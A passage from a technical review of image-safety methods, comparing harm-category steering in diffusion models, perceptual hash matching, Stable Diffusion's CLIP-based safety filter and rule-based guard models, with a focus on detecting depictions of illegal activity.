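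They also measured how much of each category's direction remained in the pooled one at each step of image generation. This measure works out to the cosine between the two directions, the same quantity as in the derivation. It was notably low for the sexual direction on sexual prompts, where that direction was most needed. They also drew the directions as arrows in three dimensions, and some pointed opposite ways. The drawing is weaker evidence, because reducing directions with thousands of numbers to three dimensions can distort the angles between them.

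### Choosing one category at each step

Xiang and colleagues' remedy is to use only one category at a time. At each step, the network predicts the noise once for the user's prompt c, once without a prompt, and once for each harm text nᵢ. The method then compares two differences:

cos(ε(x, nᵢ) − ε(x), ε(x, c) − ε(x))

The category with the highest cosine is the one the prompt is currently pulling the image towards most strongly. The generator steers away only from that category and repeats the comparison at the next step, so the chosen category can change during generation.

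On T2VSafetyBench, the collection that supplied the test prompts, this lowered the flagged rate from 25.2% with ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion to 9.8%. On I2P the rate fell less, from 12.7% to 10.2%. For the illegal-activity prompts in I2P, the method left 6.9% of images flagged. Xiang and colleagues report this as a relative reduction of 26.7%, which implies a starting rate of about 9.4%.

Changing the wording had almost as large an effect as the remedy. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the default terms with synonyms and changed nothing else, the result for ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion on T2VSafetyBench fell from 25.2% to 14.8%. Part of the advantage of choosing a category may therefore come from a default list that happens to work badly.

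Choosing the category in advance was less reliable. When GPT-4o read each prompt and picked one category for the whole image, the flagged rate on T2VSafetyBench fell to 12.3%. On Unsafe Diffusion, another collection, the rate was 20.1%, compared with 15.7% for the pooled text and 9.8% for the step-by-step method. Xiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o misclassified ambiguous prompts and couldn't revise its choice later.

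All these tests compare different harm categories, so applying their results to subtypes of illegal activity is an inference. It seems reasonable for graffiti and forged banknotes, which look about as different as nudity and violence. But subtypes might have more in common inside the generator, for instance because many of their captions mention police or crime. In that case, pooling them would work better than these tests suggest.

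If subtypes do behave like categories, a developer could give the generator separate texts for theft, drugs, vandalism and counterfeiting and let it choose. This would be slow, because choosing among seven categories raised the time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds, or about one second for each extra text. Splitting illegal activity into five subtypes would make eleven texts and take roughly 14 seconds per image. The method would also have to pick the nearest text for any offence not on the list. If the list left out counterfeiting, for example, and the nearest text to a forged banknote was "theft", steering away from theft might do little.

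### Five subtypes of illegal activity in one training set

Chrabąszcz and colleagues come closest to testing steering on subtypes. Their SafeSteerDataset contains 2,300 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, with 100 pairs for each of 23 subtypes. Five of these are the subtypes of illegal activity listed earlier, which range from theft to explosions. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ten situations for each subtype and ten pairs for each situation. One unsafe prompt describes a thief hot-wiring a car, and another describes someone pressing counterfeit Xanax pills in a makeshift lab.

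Using equal numbers of pairs for each offence prevents one from dominating simply because it is common. Vandalism has no subtype of its own. Some of the explosions aren't obviously crimes, such as a car blowing up as it leaves a petrol station, so a direction trained on these pairs may partly represent fire.

The simplest way to use the dataset is to average all the differences into one vector. If all 23 subtypes had unrelated directions of equal length, the mean would have a cosine of only 0.21 with each. Chrabąszcz and colleagues argue that a single vector can't handle such variety, and illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy example of four clusters of points at the corners of a square. The two clusters on one diagonal need to move inwards, and the other two need to move outwards. If the layout is symmetrical, these movements cancel and the mean difference is zero. A map that treats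 each region separately can move all four clusters correctly.

The example shows that one vector can fail completely even when every cluster has a simple solution. But Chrabąszcz and colleagues designed the clusters to conflict, so the example isn't evidence that real generators arrange theft, drugs and counterfeiting this way.

Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport, replaces the fixed vector with a correction that depends on the activation h:

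new h = h + α · g(h) · [T(h) − h]

T is a small neural network that estimates where a safe version of the activation h would lie. The gate g(h) is 1 if h falls in a region typical of unsafe activations and 0 otherwise, though some versions fix it at 1. The correction T(h) − h can differ between a picture of a robbery and one of a forged banknote, whereas an ordinary steering vector applies the same correction to every picture.

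Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained T to minimise the distance between T(unsafe activation) and the activation of its safe partner. In most versions they added a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving activations that were already safe. They tested the method on the image diffusion model Z-Image and on Infinity, which predicts an image piece by piece. They used ShieldGemma 2 to judge the results.

The table gives flagged rates for unsafe prompts. It also gives CLIP scores, which measure how well images match harmless captions, to check for side effects. Linear-ACT is an earlier method that rescales and shifts each number in the activation separately.

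| Method | Z-Image, flagged | Z-Image, caption match | Infinity, flagged | Infinity, caption match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.91% | 0.35 | 31.74% | 0.33 |
| Mean difference | 9.57% | 0.34 | 12.17% | 0.32 |
| Linear-ACT | 2.61% | 0.22 | 2.61% | 0.16 |
| Conditioned Activation Transport | 6.96% | 0.33 | 4.78% | 0.32 |

Linear-ACT had the lowest flagged rates, but it badly damaged ordinary images. Flagged rates mean little without a measure of image quality, because a ruined picture doesn't show a crime.

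Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs, which leaves 230 for testing. On Z-Image, steering with the mean difference left 22 images flagged, and the new method left 16. That six-image gap is too small to show that a curved map is needed, since the mean difference removed nearly three quarters of the flagged images with little harm to the rest. The gap was larger on Infinity, where the mean difference left 28 images flagged and the new method left 11.

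However, these results depend heavily on the settings. On Infinity, the 4.78% came from λ = 0.5 with a gate that uses minimum and maximum values. With the same gate and λ at 0.25 or 0.75, between 21% and 31% of images were flagged at every strength. It is hard to see why only the middle value should work. On Z-Image, the full results include a version of the method without the λ penalty that left 1.74% of images flagged, or four images, with a caption match of 0.33. The advantage over a plain mean difference could therefore be larger than six images, but an engineer would need fresh test prompts to find out which settings work best.

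The detector also scored each harm category separately, apparently averaging over all 230 prompts. For illegal activity on Z-Image, the score was 21.57% in runs where the gate never opened, which amounts to no steering. The mean difference lowered this score by 65%, to 7.49%, and lowered the scores for the other five categories by 71% to 79%. The new method lowered the illegal-activity score by 74%, to 5.68%.

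A single mean direction removed illegal activity less completely than any other category, as expected if its subtypes are less alike than those of other categories. But the differences are small, and false alarms or missed offences could distort them, as they can with Q16. Every test prompt explicitly describes something unsafe, yet ShieldGemma 2 flagged only about a third of the unsteered images.

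Chrabąszcz and colleagues repeated the experiment with sexual content alone to see whether a narrower concept is easier to steer. The mean difference removed 82% of the flagged images on Z-Image, up from 72% for all categories together, but 53% on Infinity, down from 62%. The percentages imply a test set of only 41 prompts, so the mean difference and the new method differ by a single image on Z-Image.

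None of these experiments left a subtype out of training. The test prompts came from the same 23 subtypes as the training prompts, and probably from many of the same situations. A flexible map like T might do worse than a fixed vector on a missing subtype, because it has learned corrections only for activations like those in its training set. The leave-one-out test described earlier for classifiers would show whether it does, and the dataset has 100 unsafe prompts for each held-out subtype.

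### One vector or several

*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (June 2026) used 1,000 of these prompt pairs to test whether a safety direction found in a language model also works in an image generator. The direction is the mean difference between the activations of a model such as Llama 3.1 8B on safe and unsafe prompts. A simple map, fitted on 27,000 harmless texts, translates this direction into the activation space of the generator's text encoder. The method then rescales the translated vector and adds it to the encoder's activations during generation.

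The table shows the share of images flagged on I2P for four generators. An image counted as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The last row uses a direction translated from Llama 3.1 with a linear map.

| Direction | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Six category names joined together | 14.9% | 17.9% | 40.7% | 28.3% |
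| Mean difference from the generator | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| Mean difference from Llama 3.1 | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |

The translated direction worked nearly as well as one computed in the generator itself. A single vector averaged over six harm categories removed between 58% and 72% of the flagged images. That would be surprising if the categories' directions were unrelated, since the mean would then have a cosine of only about 0.41 with each. Random vectors hardly lowered the flagged rate on the two Flux models, so the mean difference must have captured something about harm. On Z-Image-Turbo, a random vector removed 44% of the flagged images and also made images match their captions less well, so some of the reduction on that model probably comes from general damage to its output.

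These results look much better for pooling than those of Xiang and colleagues. The training material may explain part of the difference. Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from a list of words, while the mean difference comes from paired prompts that keep the scene almost constant. In the table, a direction made from the six category names did worse than the one made from paired examples on every generator, and it failed completely on Qwen-Image. Words such as "hate" and "violence" mean much besides harm, and paired prompts cancel much of that other meaning. The two studies also used different generators, prompts and steering strengths, so the comparison is only suggestive.

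The cross-model study also computed a separate vector for each of the six categories and used them in two ways. The uniform version weights all six equally, which adds the same average vector to every prompt, so it has the same limits as any other single direction. The oracle version uses the correct I2P label to choose the matching vector. On Flux1-Schnell, the oracle version had lower flagged rates than a single global vector at a similar caption match, and the uniform version's rates fell between the two.

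Matching the vector to the category therefore helps, but a real generator doesn't receive prompts with the correct label attached. The study reports flagged rates for I2P as a whole, not for illegal activity separately. Even the oracle uses one vector for all illegal activity, so it can't show whether separate vectors for drugs and counterfeiting would work better.

Some evidence on separate vectors for different offences comes from text. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering method for language models that estimates which harms a prompt involves. For each of seven categories, it stores the average activations of safe and unsafe examples. If a new prompt's activation is closer to a category's unsafe average, that category's direction gets a weight between 0 and 1. The method then turns the activation towards the sum of the weighted directions,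 by a larger angle when the estimated risk is higher.

Two of the categories, drugs and financial crime, would both count as illegal activity under many image policies. These are the shares of harmful prompts to which Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe response, with 200 prompts per category:

| Method | Drugs | Financial crime | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.5% | 62.5% | 72.4% |
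| Separate directions, correct category given | 71.5% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Plain mean difference | 85.0% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| Weighted directions | 93.0% | 91.0% | 92.7% |

The weighted method did best, but the plain mean difference did better than separate directions with the correct category supplied, so knowing the category evidently doesn't guarantee better steering. The methods also differ in how they build their directions and how strongly they steer, so we can't attribute the gap between the last two rows to the weighting alone.

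The plain mean difference was less dependable on a harder test, in which each prompt involved two to five harms. On another model, Qwen3-8B, it slightly reduced safe responses, from 83.3% without steering to 81.7%, or about ten prompts out of 628. Separate directions reached 87.3% when the correct categories were supplied, and Wang and colleagues report that their weighted method did better than that. Pictures can also combine offences, such as a scene with drugs, cash and a stolen car. A generator that steers away from only one at a time could leave the others in place.

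## What do filters based on visual similarity catch and miss?

A similarity filter stores reference images or texts and blocks any new image that is close enough to one of them. Depending on the method, a match can require an identical file or only a loose resemblance. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a Facebook diagram that orders the methods from strictest to loosest, from comparing the exact bits of images to comparing the features a machine-learning model extracts from them. The looser methods find more matches but need more computing power.

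### Exact and perceptual hashes

The strictest filter computes a cryptographic hash, a short string that identifies a file, and looks for the same string in a database. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains that changing one pixel produces a completely different hash. The filter therefore almost never confuses two different files, but it misses the same picture saved in another format.

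A perceptual hash is designed to stay nearly the same when the picture looks nearly the same. Ofcom gives a simplified example. A program converts a photograph to grey, shrinks it, divides it into a 5 × 5 grid and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the others. Row by row, the result is:

01000 01010 01010 01111 11011

To compare two hashes a and b, the filter counts the positions where they differ. This count is the Hamming distance d, and the rule has a single threshold t:

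match if d(a, b) ≤ t

Suppose a lower-quality copy of the photograph has the hash 01000 01010 01110 01111 11011, which differs from the original's hash in one position. An unrelated photograph might have the hash 10110 01001 11010 00101 10100, which differs from the original's in 13 of the 25 positions. That is about half, as one would expect if a coin toss decided each digit.

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, also divides the picture into squares but measures the edges in each one. PDQ, which Facebook made freely available in 2019 (*Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*), breaks the picture into waves of light and dark, which gives 256 values. Each bit of the hash records whether one value is above the median.

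*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) gives a distance of 30 bits or fewer as a good threshold for a PDQ match, while PDQ's own instructions, quoted in an implementation on pkg.go.dev, give 31. The two thresholds are equivalent for ordinary pictures because half the bits in a normal PDQ hash are 1s, so the distance between two such hashes is always even.

Two random PDQ hashes differ in about 128 of their 256 bits. If every bit were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be √256 / 2 = 8, which would put the threshold about 12 standard deviations below the average. Real hashes aren't quite that random, but in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) made about 50 million comparisons between unrelated Flickr photographs and found that the PDQ distances also clustered tightly around half the bits.

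A copy's hash usually differs from the original's by far less than the matching threshold. Dalins and colleagues converted images from ten Australian police investigations to other file formats, and 99.96% of the converted images still matched their originals. About 95% had exactly the same hash.

Not every perceptual hash separates images this well. McKeown and Buchanan also tested a 44-bit hash based only on colours, and three of its values were each shared by more than 20,000 of the million photographs.

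PDQ works well because "a copy of this image" is an even narrower concept than Pikachu. PDQ doesn't capture what the picture is about. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. Microsoft's *Organizations, Businesses & Non-Profits* likewise explains that PhotoDNA can't identify a person or an object. The hash of a photograph of a forged banknote would match copies of that photograph, but probably not a new photograph of the same note on another table.

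### Legal duties about known images

Hash matching avoids the problem of generalisation because a person decides once that an image is illegal and the filter only has to recognise that image again. This makes hash matching a practical basis for legal duties.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for this. An exact file hash would be enough if "identical" means the same file, but finding the same picture in another format requires a perceptual hash.

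In the UK, Ofcom's first codes of practice under the Online Safety Act took effect in March 2025. They recommend that certain services use hash matching to detect known images of child sexual abuse. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed similar measures for terrorist content and for intimate images shared without consent.

These duties don't require a platform to recognise a new picture of a broad concept. A platform could use the same method against some kinds of illegal activity, such as a fraudulent advertisement that is repeatedly reposted. In its 2022 report, Ofcom noted that shared databases for fraudulent advertisements or images promoting illegal drug use didn't exist but were feasible in theory. Such a database would stop known advertisements, but each new picture scammers used would need its own entry.

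Hash matching has the same limitation for image generators. A newly generated picture is usually not a copy of anything in a database, so the filter can't stop its first appearance. Once somebody reports the picture and a moderator adds its hash, the filter can stop it from spreading.

Exact and perceptual matching also work well together. Microsoft's *How we use Technology to detect harmful content* describes using both MD5, a cryptographic hash, and PhotoDNA on photos and videos shared through its consumer services. The exact check needs little computing power, and the perceptual one finds copies whose files have changed.

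### From copies to resemblance

A looser filter compares embeddings. It stores the embeddings r₁ to r_K of K references, computes the embedding z of each new image, and looks for the nearest reference:

score = highest of cos(z, r₁), …, cos(z, r_K)

The filter scores an image by its similarity to a set of references, which can be pictures, texts or prototypes. Engineers call this comparison a nearest-neighbour search. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter blocks the image.

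Apple's NeuralHash falls between perceptual hashes and embedding filters. A neural network computes an embedding, and a second step turns it into a 96-bit hash. In the standard form of this step, each bit records which side of a plane through the embedding space the embedding is on. If the planes are random, the number of bits that differ between two images, called the Hamming distance, is a rough measure of the cosine similarity of their embeddings. On average, the share of bits that differ is the angle between the embeddings divided by 180°, so two embeddings at a right angle differ in half of the 96 bits, and two with a cosine similarity of 0.9, or an angle of about 26°, differ in about 14.

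Filters that use learned features can also match unrelated pictures. Ofcom shows two unaltered ImageNet pictures that look different to people but have the same NeuralHash.

Two images can also be close to the same reference without being close to each other. If both have a cosine similarity of at least s with a reference, where s is positive, the angle between them can be up to twice as large as the angle between either image and the reference. Their similarity to each other can therefore be as low as:

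2s² − 1

If two images each have a cosine similarity of 0.85 to a reference image, their similarity to each other is at least 0.445. At 0.70, that minimum falls to −0.02, so the two images' embeddings may have nothing in common. One image may be unsafe and resemble the reference because of what is happening in it, while the other is harmless and shares only the colours and setting.

### Stable Diffusion's safety filter

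Stable Diffusion comes with a filter of this kind that uses texts as references. CLIP turns each generated image into an embedding, and the filter compares it with stored embeddings of unwanted concepts. If the image is too close to one of them, the user gets a black picture instead.

The code that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released for the filter contains 17 concepts, each with its own threshold. For each concept, it computes:

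result = cosine similarity − threshold + adjustment

The filter blocks the image if any of the 17 results is above zero. The adjustment is normally zero, but it rises to 0.01 if the image exceeds the threshold for any of three further concepts, labelled "special care". These concepts can't block an image themselves. Suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.200 and an image scores 0.195. The image normally passes, but if it also triggers a special-care concept, the result becomes 0.005 and the filter blocks it. According to a comment in the code, a larger adjustment makes the filter stronger but also more likely to block harmless images.

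The developers kept the filter's concepts secret. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, written for the generator's model card, says that secrecy makes the filter harder to reverse-engineer and that people set the thresholds by hand. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* names CLIP as the parent model but leaves most other fields blank.

Still, the filter is fairly clearly meant to catch sexual content. Qu and colleagues give "sexual", "nude" and "sex" as examples of its concepts, and they scored it only on sexual images. It reached an F1 of 0.833 on web images and 0.727 on AI-generated ones. Flagging every image would have scored 0.817 and 0.757, because most of the images in this category were unsafe. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022) cites earlier research that found that the filter does not check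 for violence or gore. There is little reason to expect a filter based on such concepts to block images of forged banknotes or burglaries.

The filter also blocks harmless pictures. Stöckl used Stable Diffusion to generate ten images for each of 26,204 nouns, with dictionary definitions as prompts. The filter blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 images, or 1.76%. Some of the nouns were sexual, so not all of the blocked images were mistakes, but one of the blocked terms was "system clock".

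Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured the false alarms directly by running the filter on three collections of images they treated as safe:

| Collection | Images | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures without people | 11,685 | 131 | 1.1% |
| MSCOCO, pictures with people | 11,628 | 144 | 1.2% |
| Google Conceptual Captions, web pictures with people | 11,106 | 520 | 4.7% |

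The flagged pictures included sausages, bananas and doughnuts. Leu and colleagues hid random parts of the images to see which affected the result, and for doughnuts it was the area around the hole. They suspect some of the secret concepts correspond to similar shapes. Two other classifiers in the study, both trained on example images, flagged none of the pictures that showed only food. One of them also used CLIP embeddings, so the mistakes probably come from the comparison with stored texts and not from CLIP alone. However, that classifier flagged an even larger share of the web pictures with people, at 7.5%.

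False-alarm rates of this size matter a lot when unsafe images are rare. If 1,000 in a million images are unsafe, a 1.1% rate means about 11,000 false alarms. Even if the filter caught all 1,000 unsafe images, only about 8% of the images it blocked would be unsafe. Leu and colleagues didn't measure how many unsafe images the filter misses. They also tested it on photographs from existing collections, so the rates for generated images may differ.

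Schramowski and colleagues decided against using the filter in their experiments because of its high false-positive rate. They considered it suitable for warning users and for hiding potentially inappropriate pictures, where a mistake does less harm.

### A case that no threshold can solve

In Stable Diffusion's filter, a harmless picture of a doughnut can lie close to a sexual concept despite their different meanings. Pictures of one broad concept can also lie far apart. In a nearest-neighbour test by Tater and colleagues, the images closest to a picture of an abstract noun nearly always belonged to other nouns. When both problems occur together, there may be no similarity threshold that separates harmful images from harmless ones well.

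Suppose a filter for illegal activity has a single reference, a photograph of somebody spraying graffiti on a wall at night. Four new pictures receive these made-up scores:

- Another picture of illegal graffiti: 0.85
- A commissioned mural: 0.70
- A burglar at a door in a dark street: 0.60
- A forged banknote: 0.35

No threshold can both let the mural through, which requires a value above 0.70, and block all three illegal pictures, which requires a value of 0.35 or lower.

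The next table shows the results at different thresholds, assuming 100 images of each kind. The last column recalculates F1 with 10,000 murals instead of 100, because harmless images are much more common on most platforms.

| Threshold | What the filter blocks | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with 10,000 murals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Nothing | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Graffiti | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
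| 0.65 | Graffiti and murals | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | Graffiti, murals and burglaries | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | Everything | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

Blocking everything gives the best F1 when the test set has equal numbers of murals and illegal images. With 10,000 murals, the best F1 comes from catching only graffiti, which misses two thirds of the illegal images. A developer who chose the threshold on the balanced set would therefore block every mural on the platform.

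Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because the problem is their order. The filter ranks a mural above a burglary and a forged banknote, so it ranks the illegal picture higher in only one of the three possible comparisons, fewer than the half expected by chance.

Every similarity filter has to trade false matches against missed ones. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* describes this trade-off for copies, where a stricter threshold avoids false matches but may miss some altered copies, and leaves the choice of threshold to the user. Many thresholds work well for this task because copies and unrelated images usually get very different similarity scores. When the target is a broad concept, the scores of images that show it and images that don't can overlap so much that no threshold works well.

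### Adding references

The obvious fix is to store at least one reference for each subtype. Suppose the developer adds a photograph of a burglary and one of a forged banknote, and new pictures of these subtypes now score 0.90 against their nearest reference. The graffiti still scores 0.85. If the mural resembles neither new reference, it still scores 0.70, and a threshold of 0.80 separates it from all three illegal pictures.

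But each new reference has harmless look-alikes of its own. A genuine banknote, which used to be far from any reference, might now score 0.89 and be blocked. The developer could set a separate threshold for each reference, as Stable Diffusion's filter does, but the gap between 0.89 and 0.90 is too small to rely on.

Adding references can only raise an image's highest score. At a fixed threshold, the filter will therefore never catch fewer unsafe images than before, and it will never raise fewer false alarms. If each of K references wrongly matches a share f of harmless images, and these errors are independent, the overall false-alarm rate is:

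1 − (1 − f)^K

With f = 0.1%, 17 references give a rate of 1.7%, and 500 references give 39%. The real increase should be smaller, because references for the same subtype will often match the same harmless pictures.

Storing harmless pictures as references too can offset some of this. For example, the filter could store a few commissioned murals and block a picture only if it is closer to an unsafe reference than to a safe one. This works if murals and vandalism tend to look different, for instance because murals are more carefully painted. The filter still can't distinguish between two painted walls that look alike and differ only in whether the owner agreed to the painting.

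The developer also has to know which subtypes are missing. Cai and colleagues computed 16 such references, or prototypes, for illegal activity. Several covered graffiti, but none recognisably covered arson or online fraud. Doubling the number of prototypes might only have added more for graffiti.

### Searching near known examples

Developers can also use similarity to find the missing examples. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator, DALL·E 2. It first trained a classifier on a few hundred labelled examples per category, then improved the classifier in rounds.

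To find unsafe images that the classifier missed, OpenAI repeatedly trained it on part of the labelled data and tested it on the rest. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled collection for the nearest neighbours of the unsafe images that the classifier tended to label as safe, and people labelled the results. In another step, people labelled images that the classifier had flagged, which corrected its false alarms.

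The same procedure could help with forged banknotes. Suppose a collection of 10 million images contains 100 of them. Labelling images at random would find one forgery per 100,000 images on average. If 40 of the 1,000 images closest to a known forgery also showed forgeries, labelling those 1,000 would find all 40. Many of the other 960 would show genuine money, and could be used to train the classifier to tell genuine notes from forgeries, as far as the difference is visible.

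Here, similarity only determines which pictures people look at. A harmless look-alike takes someone a few seconds to check, whereas an automatic filter would wrongly block it. The approach can therefore work with much weaker similarity scores than a filter can.

The search still needs a first example. If the labelled data contains graffiti and drug sales but no forged banknotes, the search will look for images similar to the graffiti and drug sales, and may never find the banknotes. Someone has to think of counterfeiting first, or find a case through a user's report.

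### Splitting the category into visible parts

The most thorough repair is to replace the single score for illegal activity with separate scores for things a picture can show, such as drugs or weapons. Commercial moderation services already work this way for other broad categories. Hive's *Visual Moderation* documentation describes a classifier that gives separate scores for many kinds of sexual content, including sexual activity, sex toys, male underwear and female swimwear. A platform combines these scores to fit its rules. For example, a platform that accepts swimwear can allow pictures that score above 0.9 for both "suggestive" and female swimwear, and still block other suggestive pictures.

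Hive's definitions also specify which depictions count. The class for general sexual content includes drawings and artwork, while the class for bras covers only photographs. Another class flags realistic nudity but not classical paintings or textbook diagrams. When a picture is made up of several smaller ones, the label for general sexual content is based on the most explicit part. This rule covers the grids that confused the classifiers in UnsafeBench, although the classifier may not follow its written definition.

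Other providers have divided up harmful content in similar ways. In 2024, the documentation for Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, listed labels including drugs and tobacco, alcohol, gambling, weapons and hate symbols, but no general label for illegal activity. The moderation model that OpenAI released in September 2024 could check images for violence, self-harm and sexual content, but its new category for illicit behaviour covered only text.

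Visible parts are probably easier to recognise, since Q16 did far better on drug crimes than on illegal trade in tests by Zhang and colleagues. A separate score for each part also lets a developer see at once if the weapon detector fails.

Splitting the category also changes the rule. A drug detector looks for pills and syringes, which appear in hospitals as well as in drug deals. A platform can ban all pictures of injections, so that the classifier no longer has to judge whether the drug use is legal. This rule is much easier to apply, but the platform will also remove a nurse's picture of a vaccination. Alternatively, the platform can add conditions, such as whether the setting is medical, but some of these will be hard to judge.

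Some offences have no visible object that identifies them. Online fraud often has no object to detect. Counterfeiting involves a visible object, but a banknote detector would flag every picture of money, genuine or forged. Suppose 300 of 1,000 illegal pictures show drugs, 200 show weapons, and 500 show neither. Even perfect detectors for drugs and weapons would catch only half of the pictures.

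## Do models that judge images by a written rule do better?

A written rule can cover depictions that are missing from the training data. "No forged money" applies to a forged euro note on a kitchen table even if every forgery in the training data was a dollar bill. A developer can add the rule without collecting any pictures, and can also write rules for offences that have no typical object, such as online fraud.

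A written rule helps only if the model can apply it to the picture. Suppose a policy bans pictures of forged banknotes unless they warn people about forgeries. A guard model has to recognise the banknotes, notice a sign of forgery, such as two notes with the same serial number, and interpret the rule correctly, including the exception. It may also need a fact from outside the picture, such as whether the person who posted it works for a bank's fraud team. An error at any of these steps can produce the wrong verdict, and a verdict of "safe" with no explanation doesn't show which step failed.

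Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, separate reading the rule from looking at the picture. In their system, GUARDEN, a language model breaks each rule into simple statements about objects and their relations, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The banknote rule might become:

violation = (two banknotes) and (same serial number on both) and not (warning text)

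An object detector, a text reader and a depth model look for evidence of each statement, and ordinary code computes the verdict. If the verdict is wrong, a developer can look up which statement failed.

Kim and colleagues tested GUARDEN on a US food code, New York's building code, Meta's content standards and the UK advertising code. A method got credit only for naming the rule that an image broke. All three methods below used the same vision-language model, Gemma 4 26B, and the scores are F1:

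| Method | Food | Construction | Platform content | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text in the prompt | 0.454 | 0.786 | 0.266 | 0.571 |
| Similarity of image and rule text | 0.816 | 0.842 | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| GUARDEN | 0.844 | 0.864 | 0.690 | 0.749 |

Putting the rule text in the prompt, which is how most guard models work, did worse than a similarity score in three of the four domains. On platform content, this method found only 16.5% of the violations. GUARDEN did best in all four domains, but a stronger model, GPT-5.4, had broken down the rules for it in advance.

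Kim and colleagues show that bigger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, also sometimes get a rule's logic wrong or misjudge what is in the picture.

GUARDEN still has trouble with abstract words, because object detectors often can't find what the words refer to. When that happens, a vision-language model suggests substitute keywords until the detector finds something with enough confidence. For "counterfeit money", the substitute might be "banknote", which would not distinguish fake notes from real ones.

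### The same pictures under five policies

A model that follows a rule should also change its verdict when the rule changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* tests this with a benchmark called SafeEditBench. The researchers took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used Google's Nano Banana image editor to change only the part that made each one unsafe, such as turning a weapon into a camera. Each image and its edited version share a scene and style, so a model has to detect the changed part to tell them apart. This is the reverse of the banknote problem, in which very different pictures belong to one category.

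Annotators labelled the same 62 pairs under five policies that Gemini wrote. Under L1, the most permissive, none of the images is unsafe. L2 allows sexually suggestive pictures, L3 and L4 are close to ordinary norms, and L5 bans even a kiss. Under L5, 59% of the images are unsafe, so some of the edited twins must break that policy too.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. They used fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the correct answer, and reinforcement learning (RL), the reward-based method behind ProGuard. The scores are F1, except for L1, which has no unsafe images and is therefore scored by accuracy.

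| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL on L1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning on L4 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| RL on L4 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| RL on L5 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

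The paper concludes that guard models trained on one policy do poorly on others. Its most extreme example is the model fine-tuned on L1, which labelled everything safe under every policy. But every training label under L1 was "safe", so the model had nothing else to learn. Fine-tuning on other policies had much smaller effects. Fine-tuning on L4 lowered the L5 score from 0.70 to 0.58, while fine-tuning on L5 lowered the L1 score by 0.07 and changed the remaining scores by less than 0.04.

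The untrained model's results are arguably more worrying. It flagged more than half of the images under L1, although none of them broke the policy in its prompt. Its score of 0.70 under L5 is also below the 0.74 that a filter would get by flagging every image. It seems to have applied its own standard of "unsafe" whatever the policy was.

### Describing first, judging later

SafeGuard-VL, the guard model from the same paper, is a version of Qwen2.5-VL whose training separates recognising unsafe content from applying a policy. In the first stage, it learns to describe about 100,000 web images without safe or unsafe labels. Before this training, the model captions each image but tends to leave out the explicit details. Gemma 27B, a more permissive model, adds those details and keeps the rest of the sentence. SafeGuard-VL then learns to produce the fuller caption.

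The second stage uses reinforcement learning on LlavaGuard's training images. The model receives an image and a policy, and gets a reward if its verdict matches the label for that pair.

On UnsafeBench, the overall F1 score rose from 0.417 without training to 0.670 after the first stage and 0.722 after the second. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first stage, when the model learned to describe unsafe content but not yet to give verdicts. Without Gemma's edits, the score after the first stage was only 0.532.

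The score for illegal activity fell from 0.729 after the first stage to 0.620 after the second, below the 0.686 for flagging everything. Scores rose in seven of the other eight categories, including hate, which went from 0.338 to 0.506. The score for political content fell by 0.016.

The paper doesn't explain the drop. A likely cause, also suggested earlier for QwenGuard, is that the second stage rewards agreement with LlavaGuard's labels, whose crime category is narrower than illegal activity. The F1 scores don't show whether the model missed more illegal activity or raised more false alarms.

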